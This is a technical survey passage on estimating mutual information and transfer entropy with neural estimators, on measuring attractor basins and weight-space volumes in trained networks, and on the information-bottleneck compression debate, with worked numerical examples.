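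On pairs of raw digit images sharing 2.3 nats of information, MINE was off by 0.40 nats and MINDE-C by 0.51, while KSG, WKL and InfoNCE did not finish in the time allowed. When the images shared 5 nats through their brightness, MINDE-C was off by 0.93 nats and MINE by 2.30. The variational estimators failed on the raw pixels of colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Foresti and colleagues used a trained image network to compress each photograph to 16 numbers. On these, KSG's error was at most 0.01 nats and MINE's at most 0.02, but MINDE-J was off by at least 4. Compression probably helped because it left little in the data apart from the class. With 512 numbers per photograph, the variational estimators were still within 0.05 nats, but both versions of MINDE became numerically unstable.

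Foresti and colleagues conclude that no family of estimators is best in every case. Their unflattering results for MINDE are more convincing because two of them developed it. Developers usually test their own methods, and they have both a reason and the experience to tune them better than rival methods.

Some of the difficulty comes from mutual information itself. For two normal variables, a small error in the correlation becomes an error about $e^{2I}$ times as large in the mutual information. At 5 nats this factor is roughly 22,000, so an error of 0.00001 in the correlation changes the estimate by 0.2 nats. If rounding limits the correlation to $1-10^{-6}$, no estimate based on it can exceed 6.6 nats, which is close to where many of the low-dimensional estimates levelled off.

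### A protocol for high-dimensional data

Abdelaleem and colleagues asked whether variational estimators could work with fewer samples than dimensions. Their main test used ten pairs of hidden variables that share 4 bits of information in total. Random networks turned the ten variables on each side into 500, and the estimator received only these larger sets.

With limited data, a critic eventually memorizes its training pairs, and the estimate on those pairs keeps rising past the true value. The estimate on held-out pairs rises at first and then collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore report the training estimate from the point in training when the held-out estimate peaks. They don't report the held-out estimate because it was too low in all their experiments. Their rule assumes that the critic is already close to the best possible one, and they acknowledge that their argument for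 the rule is loose.

They also regularize the critic, which converts $X$ and $Y$ into two short lists of numbers and scores each pair by how well the lists match. The regularized version adds noise to these lists and penalizes deviations from a standard normal distribution, which makes it harder for the critic to memorize individual pairs.

Regularization helped when the true value was 8 bits. InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, its cap for batches of 128. SMILE, Song and Ermon's estimator that limits extreme ratios, overshot badly as the sample grew. With regularization, SMILE stayed close to 8 bits with a few hundred samples or more. In these experiments, regularization extended the usable range to about 10 bits.

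The last step corrects for bias from small samples. The experimenter estimates the information from the full data, then from each half, each third and so on to tenths. If the bias is inversely proportional to the sample size, it doubles for halves and quadruples for quarters, so the average estimates lie on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts. For example, estimates of 4.4 bits from the full data, 4.8 from halves and 5.6 from quarters extrapolate to 4.0 bits for an unlimited sample. If the line curves, the experimenter drops the estimates from the smallest parts and checks again. If it still curves when only the estimates from fifths or larger parts remain, the protocol returns no estimate.

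On the 500-dimensional test, the protocol gave $4.1\pm0.2$ bits from 256 samples. With 16,384 samples it gave $3.7\pm0.1$, which is three error bars below the true value. The error bars come from the fitted line and don't include errors that affect every part of the data equally.

Abdelaleem and colleagues ran other methods on the same test. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, and MINDE-C and MINDE-J gave 131 and 412 bits from 16,384 samples. MINDE overestimates when samples are few, and 16,384 may well be few for 500 dimensions, which could explain why its estimates were so high here despite its success at 16 dimensions.

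For a more realistic test, Abdelaleem and colleagues paired different images of the same handwritten digit, each with 784 pixels. They rotated and rescaled one image in each pair and gave the other a noisy background. From 16,384 pairs, the protocol estimated $3.13\pm0.12$ bits, against a true value of about 3.3. The fitted line had a slight kink, which suggests that the estimate would be too low with fewer than about 4,000 pairs.

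All this depends on the shared information having a simple structure. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs of hidden variables, InfoNCE recovered only part of it, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, each pair carried only 0.008 bits, too little to separate from chance correlations, and the estimates stayed far below 4 bits. For a linear version of the problem, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any shared information grows with the square of the number of hidden pairs. Nobody knows how many hidden variables connect a language model's actions to their later effects.

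On a standard set of 40 tests that Czyż and colleagues published in 2023, the protocol usually matched or beat ordinary InfoNCE. For 50-dimensional normal data with 1.62 nats of mutual information, it gave $1.60\pm0.03$, while InfoNCE gave 1.40. But the protocol doesn't catch every failure. For one three-dimensional test with data wound into a spiral, it gave $0.69\pm0.04$ when the true value was 1.02, and the result passed the curvature check. A critic with wider layers gave $0.99\pm0.05$. When the true value is unknown, the experimenter has to try a larger critic to discover such an error.

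### Tests at higher information

InfoNCE with a batch of 512 can't measure 10 nats, and diffusion-based methods are one way to get past that limit. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, estimate mutual information from how much $Y$ helps to remove noise from $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=\tfrac12\int_0^\infty\big[\text{mmse}(\gamma)-\text{mmse}(\gamma\mid Y)\big]\,d\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and mmse is the smallest average squared error that any denoising method could achieve. For two normal variables with variance 1, the first error is $1/(1+\gamma)$. Knowing $Y$ reduces the variance of $X$ to $v=1-\rho^2$, so the second error is $v/(1+v\gamma)$. The integral then gives $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, the known mutual information of $X$ and $Y$.

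A neural network only approximates the smallest possible error. Its mistakes can raise either term, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. MMG's adaptive version concentrates on the noise levels where the network goes from failing to succeeding. Its orthogonal version replaces the difference between the two errors with the squared distance between the network's outputs with and without $Y$. For perfect networks, the squared distance equals the difference in errors, but it can't be negative and fluctuates less.

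On the same 40 tests, a version combining both changes succeeded on 39 and MINDE on 35. Yu and colleagues used 100,000 training samples per test, ten times as many as Abdelaleem and colleagues had in total. All 40 true values are below 2 nats, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the estimators work when information is high.

Yu and colleagues therefore added tests with true values between 10 and 15, using three-dimensional variables. The adaptive version was the most accurate, both on normally distributed data and on the same data after a reversible distortion. MINDE's estimates were much too low. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the very sharp functions its network has to learn when two variables determine each other almost exactly. The orthogonal versions' estimates were also too low, because a network smooths its outputs with and without $Y$, which brings them closer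 together.

The orthogonal versions did best on the 40 tests but not when the information was high. Someone who doesn't know the true value therefore can't be sure which version to use. These tests also involve only a few dimensions, so they don't show that the method could measure 15 nats between two pages of text.

### Testing transfer entropy

A test for transfer entropy needs two processes that influence each other by a known amount. One can build them from normal variables. Let $Y$ be a fresh random number with variance 1 at each step, and let

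$$X_{t+1}=aX_t+cY_t+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise with variance 1. Someone who knows only the past of $X$ predicts its next value with an error variance of $1+c^2$, and knowing $Y_t$ as well reduces this to 1. The transfer entropy from $Y$ to $X$ is therefore $\tfrac12\ln(1+c^2)$, or 0.35 nats when $c=1$. In the other direction it is exactly 0. Ten independent copies give 3.5 nats and 0, and reversible maps applied separately to each process at each step leave both values unchanged. A good test includes both directions, because an estimator may miss a real transfer or report one that doesn't exist.

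Any estimator of mutual information can serve here, since

$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_{t+1};X_t,Y_t)-I(X_{t+1};X_t)$$

for one past step of each process. But subtracting two estimates creates new problems. Suppose the first term is 10 nats and the second is 8. With a batch of 512, InfoNCE returns at most 6.24 for either, so the difference comes out near 0 and a real transfer of 2 nats disappears. Random errors add up as well. If the true transfer is 0.35 nats and each term has an independent error of 0.5 nats, the estimate will be negative about three times in ten.

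A language-model agent is an extreme case. If $X$ is its context, each new context contains nearly all of the previous one, so both terms are very large and the transfer entropy is a small difference between them. Replacing $X_{t+1}$ with only the text added at that step makes both terms much smaller. It doesn't change the transfer entropy, because the old context already determines the rest of $X_{t+1}$.

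### Checks without the true value

An experimenter studying a real agent has no true value to compare an estimate with, but can test whether the estimator has the properties that mutual information must have.

The first check is to shuffle the pairs, so that each $x$ goes with the $y$ from another sample, and run the whole estimator again, including any training. The true value is now 0. If $x$ and $y$ were independent, the original estimate would be higher than all of 99 shuffled estimates only 1% of the time. In Foresti and colleagues' test on compressed photographs, MINDE-J returned 4 nats for pairs with unrelated classes, an error that shuffling would have exposed.

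Records of an agent need more care because successive steps resemble each other. Two unrelated quantities that both drift slowly can look strongly related, and shuffling individual steps would hide this problem by destroying the drift. The experimenter should instead exchange whole runs, as Walker and Newhall did with their trials. Shuffling can't reveal an estimate that is too low, since even an estimator that always returned 0 would show no false positives.

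Other checks follow from the data-processing inequality: no processing of $Y$ can increase its mutual information with $X$. Deleting more and more of the text in $Y$, for example, should never raise the estimate by more than its random error, and a reversible change shouldn't alter it. Someone who didn't know that the true value was 128 nats could still have told from MINDE-C's drop from 100 to 50 nats that at least one of the two estimates was wrong.

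Information should also double when the experimenter joins independent samples in pairs, combining their $x$ values into one variable and their $y$ values into another. Foresti and colleagues' results for normal data allow this check, because their eight-dimensional data are equivalent to two independent copies of the four-dimensional data. MINDE-C's estimate almost exactly doubled, from 7.8 to 15.7 nats, but MINE's rose only from 6.7 to 9.7 and InfoNCE's from 5.95 to 6.24. Song and Ermon had already found that variational estimators could fail checks of this kind. Yu and colleagues report that MMG passes them.

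The last check is whether the estimate settles as the sample grows, which the subsampling protocol tests systematically. An estimate that keeps changing isn't ready to report, but a stable one may still be wrong. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied their protocol to GAN-DIME, another estimator that trains a critic, they got a nearly straight line that led to $3.51\pm0.06$ bits. They say the protocol detects the bias in this result, but the bias is visible only by comparison with the known answer of 4 bits. MINE's estimate of about 6.7 nats for data that share 8 nats hardly changed between 1,000 and 100,000 samples, so it would pass the stability check even though it would fail the doubling check.

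## Basins measured inside trained networks

Papers on trained neural networks use the word "basin" for regions in two different spaces. In activation space, a basin is the set of activations from which a network with fixed weights reaches the same attractor. In weight space, it is the region around a trained network's weights where networks behave almost identically, and researchers estimate its volume.

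Most work on activation basins uses recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every step. Without new input, the activations $x$ change according to a fixed rule, $\dot x=f(x)$. A common test is the flip-flop task, in which the network has to store which of two signals arrived last. A trained network typically does this with two attractors, one for each signal. A disturbance erases the record if it pushes the activations across the separatrix, the boundary between the two basins.

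### Fixed-point search

The older way to study such a network is to find its fixed points, the states at which its activations stop changing. A computer searches for states that minimize $q(x)=\|f(x)\|^2$, the squared speed of the activations, which is zero only at a fixed point. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) traces this technique to a 2013 paper by Sussillo and Barak.

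The next step is to linearise $f$, replacing it near a fixed point with a linear approximation. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which small perturbations grow or shrink. If all of them are negative, every small perturbation shrinks and the point is an attractor. If some are positive and others negative, the point is a saddle.

For example, the one-dimensional system $\dot x=x-x^3$ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The slope of $x-x^3$ is $1-3x^2$, which is −2 at both outer points and 1 at the middle one. The outer points are therefore attractors, and the middle point is the separatrix.

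In a network with many units, the separatrix is a surface, and linearising at a saddle gives only the surface's direction at that point. Some separatrices contain no fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak built a system whose state moves in circles and settles at a radius of either 1 or 3. Its separatrix is the circle of radius 2, where the state never stops moving, so a fixed-point search finds nothing there.

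### A function that is zero on the separatrix

Dabholkar and Barak's alternative is to learn a function $\psi(x)$ that grows exponentially along every run:

$$\nabla\psi(x)\cdot f(x)=\lambda\,\psi(x),\qquad \lambda>0$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $\psi$ changes as the network runs. Functions that satisfy this equation are called Koopman eigenfunctions. A run that starts exactly on the separatrix stays on it and often converges to a saddle. If $\psi$ is finite and continuous at the saddle, it cannot have grown exponentially forever, so it must have been zero from the start. Runs that start on either side move away from the separatrix, and $\psi$ grows without limit as they approach an attractor.

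In the one-dimensional example with $\lambda=1$, the function is $\psi(x)=x/\sqrt{|1-x^2|}$. A run starting at 0.01 takes about 5.3 time units to reach 0.9, and a run starting at 0.0001 takes about 9.9. The closer a run starts to the separatrix, the smaller $\psi$ is and the longer the run takes to move away from it.

A second neural network learns $\psi$. Training draws states at random, computes both sides of the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This needs only the value of $f$ at each state, whereas a classifier like Crabtree and colleagues' must learn from the outcomes of completed runs. The function $\psi=0$ would satisfy the equation, so Dabholkar and Barak divide the error by the error obtained after shuffling the right-hand sides among the states.

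Other unwanted solutions remain, because multiplying $\psi$ by a different constant in each basin gives another valid solution. If one of the constants is zero, $\psi$ vanishes throughout that basin. Dabholkar and Barak discourage these solutions with a penalty that keeps the average of $\psi$ near zero, so that it tends to be positive in one basin and negative in the other.

When there is more than one separatrix, $\psi$ can also miss some of them. Suppose $x$ and $y$ independently follow the one-dimensional rule. There are then four basins, separated by the lines $x=0$ and $y=0$, but a function of $x$ alone satisfies the equation and is zero only on the first line. Training several functions on states drawn from around different points of the separatrix addresses this problem. Dabholkar and Barak find these points by bisection: they run the network from the midpoint between two attractors,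 see where it ends up, and repeat with the half of the segment that crosses the separatrix.

Once $\psi$ is known, its gradient can be used to find the separatrix. Starting near a chosen state, an optimizer minimizes $|\psi|$ plus a penalty on the distance travelled. This estimates the smallest perturbation that would send the network to another attractor. The perturbation usually doesn't point straight towards that attractor.

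### How closely the learned boundary matched

Dabholkar and Barak tested the method on systems with one to three dimensions, an 11-variable model of gut bacteria, and a 64-unit recurrent network trained on the flip-flop task. On a two-dimensional slice of the gut model's state space, the learned boundary ran close to the one computed from a grid of starting states.

The separatrix of a 64-unit network can't be plotted directly, so they used random smooth curves from one attractor to the other, each of which must cross it. They ran the network from 100 points along each curve to find the crossing, then compared it with the place where $\psi$ was zero. They report "strong agreement" and show it in a plot, but give no error figure.

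All of these curves join the same two attractors, and the training states came from around a single point on the straight line between them. The test therefore provides little evidence about parts of the separatrix far from that point. Dabholkar and Barak also have no theorem linking the error in the equation to the error in the boundary's position. But training $\psi$ for the 64-unit network took only five minutes on a machine with four older graphics cards.

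Without $\psi$, it is still easy to estimate the basin share of a small network by running it from a thousand random states. But $\psi$ also identifies the most damaging kicks, which random sampling would almost never hit. It requires a rule $f$ that the experimenter can evaluate at any state. A language model recomputes its activations from the context, so experimenters usually intervene on them during a run instead, a technique called activation patching.

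### Assembling the boundary from linear pieces

The separatrix is easier to calculate in recurrent networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear as long as no unit switches between these two cases, so its state space consists of many regions with a linear rule in each.

In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) use this to construct the separatrix piece by piece. They first locate a saddle. Within the saddle's region, the states that move towards it form a flat sheet, which the eigenvectors determine exactly. They then place sample points on the sheet, run the network backwards until the points enter neighbouring regions, and fit a new flat or curved piece to the points in each region. Repeating this extends the separatrix across the state space.

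Running the network backwards requires each state to have only one possible predecessor. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage this with an extra term during training, so the method is better suited to networks trained with that term than to existing networks trained without it. The method also misses any part of the separatrix belonging to a saddle that hasn't been found.

They checked the result by running the network from points on the constructed separatrix, which should approach the saddle, and from random points, which mostly should not. Their score is close to 1 when the two groups differ clearly. It was 0.95 for a 15-dimensional network trained to choose between two options and 0.76 for a 25-dimensional network trained on recordings from a nerve cell, so the second boundary is less certain. In the worst case, the computation doubles with each additional ReLU unit, and both networks had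 only six.

In the decision network, the two attractors lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the separatrix, and Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that the two choices have about equal weight. These distances are evidence that each choice can survive a perturbation of about the same size, but they don't show that the basins occupy equal shares of state space. In the ring of oscillators, two attractors can be almost equally far from their basin boundaries and have very different shares.

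### Slices through an 81-neuron network

Another approach is to look at the basins directly, as Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) did for an 81-neuron Hopfield network in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*. A Hopfield network stores patterns as attractors. Given a damaged version of a pattern, it should settle into the attractor for the original. Training on six random patterns produced eight attractors. Five corresponded to training patterns, with two patterns sharing one attractor, and three corresponded to no training pattern.

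A grid with 101 points in each of the 81 dimensions would have more than $10^{162}$ points, so Essex and colleagues varied only two neurons, over a grid of 101 by 101 starting values. They set a third neuron to a chosen value and the other 78 to zero. They then ran the network from every grid point and coloured it by the attractor the network reached. Twelve such slices, each with a different value for the third neuron, make up a three-dimensional view. The basins had complicated shapes that changed gradually from slice to slice, and Essex and colleagues take this as evidence that the basin boundaries are continuous.

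The areas in these pictures do not measure basin shares. The two largest areas belonged to the attractors that formed first in training. Essex and colleagues suggest this is because the slices pass close to the origin, where those attractors first appeared. Every point in the slices is within about 7 units of the origin. The researchers also looked for attractors by running the network from 1,000 random states in a cube with sides of length 10, where a random state is typically about 26 units from the origin. Counting how many of these runs reached each attractor would estimate the basin shares in the cube.

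Slices are more useful for testing whether each basin boundary consists of the states that flow into a saddle with exactly one positive eigenvalue, as Essex and colleagues expected. They took four more slices, each through a different saddle of this kind, and in all four the saddle lay on a basin boundary, within numerical error.

After the first round of training, Essex and colleagues began training the network on a second set of patterns. The weights changed smoothly, but an attractor that stored one of the original patterns moved towards a saddle, met it and disappeared along with its basin. A basin measured in activation space is therefore specific to the network's weights at the time, and further training can remove it abruptly.

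### Volumes in weight space

A weight-space volume does not measure an agent's robustness to disturbance. A false search result, for example, changes an agent's context but not its weights. Suppose a network controls the corridor agent and always moves it left, wherever the food is. Many settings of the weights might produce this behaviour, so the volume could be very large, but with any of those settings the agent would still miss the food half the time.

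Researchers measure these volumes for other reasons, such as to test the hypothesis that training tends to find networks that generalize well because such networks take up more of weight space. The test requires both the probability that randomly drawn weights give a certain behaviour and the probability that training ends with that behaviour. The second probability is a basin share for the training process, with starting states drawn from the distribution of random initial weights.

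In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated the probability that training produces a given pattern of answers on a test set. They trained between 10,000 and a million small networks on the same data and counted how often each pattern occurred. They also approximated the probability that random weights give those answers, provided the weights also fit the training data. The two probabilities correlated strongly, but training can't be repeated this many times for a network that needs a lot of computation to train even once.

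Training basins may also be harder to measure than activation basins. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) shows that training a minimal two-layer network can satisfy the conditions for riddled basins. Schultz and colleagues found that estimates of the share of initial conditions in such basins depend on numerical precision.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure a local volume, the volume of weight space around a trained network (the anchor) in which predictions barely change. The measurement involves no training runs. They usually limit the change to an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats from the anchor's predictions. The measured region contains every set of weights that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line without crossing this limit.

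The calculation goes as follows. Pick a random direction $u$ in the $n$-dimensional weight space, and find the distance $r(u)$ to the edge of the region by repeatedly halving an interval. Do the same for $k$ directions, and compute

$$\hat V=V_n\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(u_i)^n$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. If every radius is the same, this is simply the volume of a ball. Otherwise, each direction contributes the volume of a ball with its own radius, and the average over all directions is exactly the volume of the region. The estimate is therefore unbiased.

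### Why the plain estimate is nearly always too small

Raising the radius to the power $n$ magnifies small differences. In 1,000 dimensions, a 1% larger radius gives about 21,000 times the volume. A few rare directions can therefore account for nearly all of the average, and a sample of a hundred directions will almost certainly miss them.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is $10^{500}$ times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones limit the radius along it to about 1.41. Raising that radius to the power 1,000 gives an estimate of only $10^{148}$ for the volume ratio. The best of 100 random directions would typically give about $10^{173}$, still too small by a factor of more than $10^{300}$. Averaging over enough directions would give the right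 ratio, but the number needed is impossible to sample.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by preconditioning, which means choosing long directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. In the example, they could shrink the long axes and stretch the short ones by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ each, which would turn the region into a ball of radius $\sqrt{10}$. The two changes cancel, so the volume stays the same, and every direction then gives the exact answer, $10^{500}$.

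For a real network, the right rescaling is unknown. Scherlis and Belrose approximate it from how sharply the loss curves along each weight, or from the running averages of squared gradients that the optimizer Adam keeps. On a small network with 4,810 weights, using only the diagonal of the curvature matrix gave a large improvement, but oddly, the full matrix gave hardly any. They have no firm explanation for this.

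The volumes could also be infinite. Some pixels in their images of handwritten digits were always blank, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behaviour. They therefore weight the space by the Gaussian distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, which makes the volume the probability that a randomly initialized network falls inside the region. This probability can be small because the region is small, or because training has moved the weights to values that are unlikely at initialization.

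### One in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability at 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or about 12 factors of ten per weight.

The true probability is probably larger than the estimate, because even the preconditioned estimate is likely to miss the longest directions, and it is very unlikely to be much smaller. A positive estimate with the right average can be $10^{100}$ times too high at most once in $10^{100}$ attempts, since otherwise those overestimates alone would pull the average above the true value. That factor is negligible in numbers with hundreds of millions of digits. When two preconditioners give different results for the same network, the larger result is therefore almost certainly more accurate, as long as the computer has found the radii correctly. So Scherlis and Belrose tune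 their preconditioners by choosing the settings that give the largest volume.

The estimate also depends on what counts as behaving alike. The comparison used predictions on only 20 passages of text, so networks inside the region could differ on other text. For Pythia, the volume was roughly proportional to the cutoff raised to the power $n/2$, so lowering the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.001 nats would divide the probability by about $10^{15\text{ million}}$.

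Some weights outside the region also behave like the anchor, because a curved path can reach places that a straight line can't. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this makes the straight-line volume an underestimate, but argues that a local measure may still be more useful. The full low-loss region may be infinite, and its parts can have very different errors on new data.

Scherlis and Belrose have no independent value to check their estimates against, so the best evidence for the method comes from comparisons between networks. Local volume fell during training, as they expected for networks learning more complex behaviour. They also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to do well on its training data but badly on a set of held-out images. It ended training with a smaller volume than a normally trained classifier, although its volume had been larger for much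 of the training.

These comparisons are between two lower bounds, and the gap between a bound and the true value can differ between networks. The bound underestimates the volume of a long, thin region more than that of a round one of the same volume. For the normal classifier, a single direction out of 1,000 gave a radius so large that it determined the whole plain estimate. The difference between the two classifiers appeared with and without preconditioning, which makes it more credible, but it could still partly reflect the shapes of the regions.

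### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes how fast a volume shrinks as the cutoff becomes stricter. Scherlis and Belrose credit it to Lau and colleagues. Let $V(c)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most $c$ above its lowest value. For small $c$,

$$V(c)\propto c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of a single weight, that weight has to stay within a distance proportional to $\sqrt c$, so $\lambda=1/2$. If 600 of a network's 1,000 weights matter in this way and the rest have no effect, $\lambda=300$. The coefficient is thus a measure of complexity, and it doesn't depend on the constant in front of $c^\lambda$. Two regions can have the same coefficient even if one is a million times larger.

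Researchers have found coefficients below $n/2$, the value for a loss that curves upwards in every direction, but Scherlis and Belrose's volumes shrank at a rate of about $n/2$. They suggest this is because they measured changes in predictions instead of training loss, or because the Gaussian weighting cuts off the flat directions.

Researchers usually estimate the coefficient with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights move randomly around the minimum. According to Scherlis and Belrose, this must run for many passes through the data before the samples are representative. Estimating local volume takes much less computation. Using 100 directions with 20 halvings each requires 2,000 evaluations of the network on a small set of inputs.

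The slower method could also help check the faster one. Scherlis and Belrose suggest combining noisy training runs by thermodynamic integration, as physicists do for packed spheres, to get a more accurate volume estimate. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related method to measure how much low-loss space lies at a given distance from a trained network. Uniformly random directions can miss most of that space, so the paper uses sequential Monte Carlo, which gradually shifts a population of samples towards weights with low loss. The benchmark is a perceptron, which is much simpler than a language model.

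## Information measured inside trained networks

Researchers have also tried to measure how much information a network's layers hold about its input. In the best-known case, they disagreed about changes in mutual information that later turned out to be mathematically impossible.

### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained a small network to sort 4,096 inputs of 12 bits each into two classes. Its hidden layers narrowed from 10 neurons to 3 and used the activation function tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's exact output with its bin. They then estimated how much information each layer shared with the input and with the correct label by counting how often each combination of bins occurred.

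Both quantities rose early in training, and then the information about the input slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression. They argued that compression discards irrelevant detail and so helps a network do well on new data. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a random part of the data at each step.

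Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced this result and then replaced tanh with ReLU. In the ReLU layers, information about the input only rose. They also found that some networks did well on new data without compressing, and that one compressed while badly overfitting. Training on all the data at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, gave about as much compression as training on random batches.

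The dispute soon turned to the estimates. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in their ReLU networks.

### Why the true value could not change

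A network without internal noise computes a layer's activations $T$ exactly from the input $X$. If the input is continuous, each further binary digit of an activation narrows down the input more, and the digits never end, so the mutual information between $X$ and $T$ is infinite.

The 4,096 inputs are discrete, so their entropy is only 12 bits. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the information is still uninformative in this case. If the activation function is strictly monotone, as tanh is, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. The layer then identifies the input, and they share all 12 bits throughout training. (ReLU is not strictly monotone, so a ReLU layer can genuinely merge inputs.)

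The fall in the tanh network's estimates must therefore have come from the binning. For example, suppose a single tanh neuron receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and its weight grows during training. The four outputs always differ, so the true mutual information stays at 2 bits.

| Weight | The four outputs | Estimate with bins of width 0.5 | Estimate with bins of width 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
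| 0.1 | ±0.10, ±0.29 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.99999 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With wide bins, the estimated information rises and then falls, while with narrow bins it does not change. If the weight reached 5, the narrow bins would also give 1 bit. Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the estimates for the original network with several bin widths, and the curves approached 12 bits as the bins narrowed.

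This also explains the difference between tanh and ReLU. As the weights grow, tanh outputs cluster near −1 and 1, so many inputs fall into the same few bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more bins.

Even for ReLU, the result depends on how activations are binned. Saxe and colleagues used one set of bins for all layers, reaching up to the largest activation during training. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reports that the largest activation could differ by a factor of 100 between layers and stages of training. At some stages, all of a layer's activations therefore fell into the lowest bin.

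Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for each layer at each stage of training, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. They applied this method to 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their initial weights. Some compressed, some only fitted and others hardly changed, so the average across networks was nearly flat. A penalty on large weights produced strong compression on average. Only compression in the output layer was associated with better performance on new data.

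Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, considers these results particularly hard to interpret because the bins change during training. A fall in the estimate could reflect a change in the activations or in the bins.

### Adding noise

Another solution is to study networks whose mutual information is finite. Goldfeld and colleagues add a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron. This noise hides small differences between activations, so the mutual information becomes roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that remain distinguishable in a layer's output.

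To estimate it, they place a Gaussian bump around each noiseless activation pattern and calculate the entropy of all the bumps together. They then subtract the average entropy that remains when the input is known. They prove an error bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples but grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For an error of about 0.8 nats in the small tanh network, the bound required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the results.

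With noise of standard deviation 0.005, the tanh network compressed. The information in its last hidden layer rose until the 28th pass through the data and began to fall around the 80th, when inputs of the same class started to cluster. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the neurons from saturating, the compression almost disappeared, yet accuracy on new data was 98% instead of 97%. In this network, at least, good performance did not require compression.

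The result still depends on the noise level. With much larger noise, the activations clustered but the information hardly fell, because the noise had already blurred the differences within each cluster. Noise level therefore plays much the same role as bin width, but this noise is part of the network, so the estimate describes distinctions that later layers can use. If an experimenter adds noise only when taking the measurement, the noise level is as arbitrary as a bin width.

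Noise can also make a network less accurate. A network that classifies handwritten digits made about 50 errors on 10,000 images without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

Many networks already have randomness during training from dropout, which switches off neurons at random. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, prove that with this ordinary kind of dropout, the information between the input and a layer is still infinite. The on–off pattern of $N$ neurons has at most $N$ bits of entropy, so it can remove at most $N$ bits. The only exception is when the pattern always cuts the layer off from the input, which makes the information zero.

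Multiplying each neuron's output by a continuous random factor makes the information finite under mild conditions. Adilova and colleagues measured it in three image classifiers with this kind of dropout. Their estimator showed clear compression in all three, while binning showed none. They suggest that either the compression is not geometric or binning had too few samples. The second explanation seems likely for layers this wide. With 10,000 images, a binned estimate cannot exceed 13.3 bits, and it stays at that maximum as long as every image has its own combination of bins.

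### Networks with a limited number of states

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for bins by training networks whose neurons can take only 256 values, which is 8 bits of precision. The rounding happens inside the network during training, so later layers cannot use any information it removes. There are only 4,096 possible inputs, one for each 12-bit string, so Lorenzen and colleagues could run them all and calculate the information exactly.

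The experiment trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks. The tanh networks compressed in the output layer and the last hidden layer, while their earlier layers kept nearly all the information. The ReLU networks compressed only in the output layer. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right about such networks, although their binned estimates were unreliable evidence.

The method is less useful for networks that do harder tasks well. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues saw some compression in a network that passed everything through a layer of two neurons, but that network was only about 90% accurate. Wider networks were more than 95% accurate, but nearly all their layers kept the maximum amount of information throughout training and so showed no compression.

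Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, use neurons that output only 0 or 1. A layer of $D$ neurons then has $2^D$ possible states, and its information about the input equals the entropy of those states. To find out how many neurons they could study, they applied the plug-in estimator to 1,000 samples of random binary vectors with known entropy. The estimates began to fall below the true values at about 8 neurons and levelled off at $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits.

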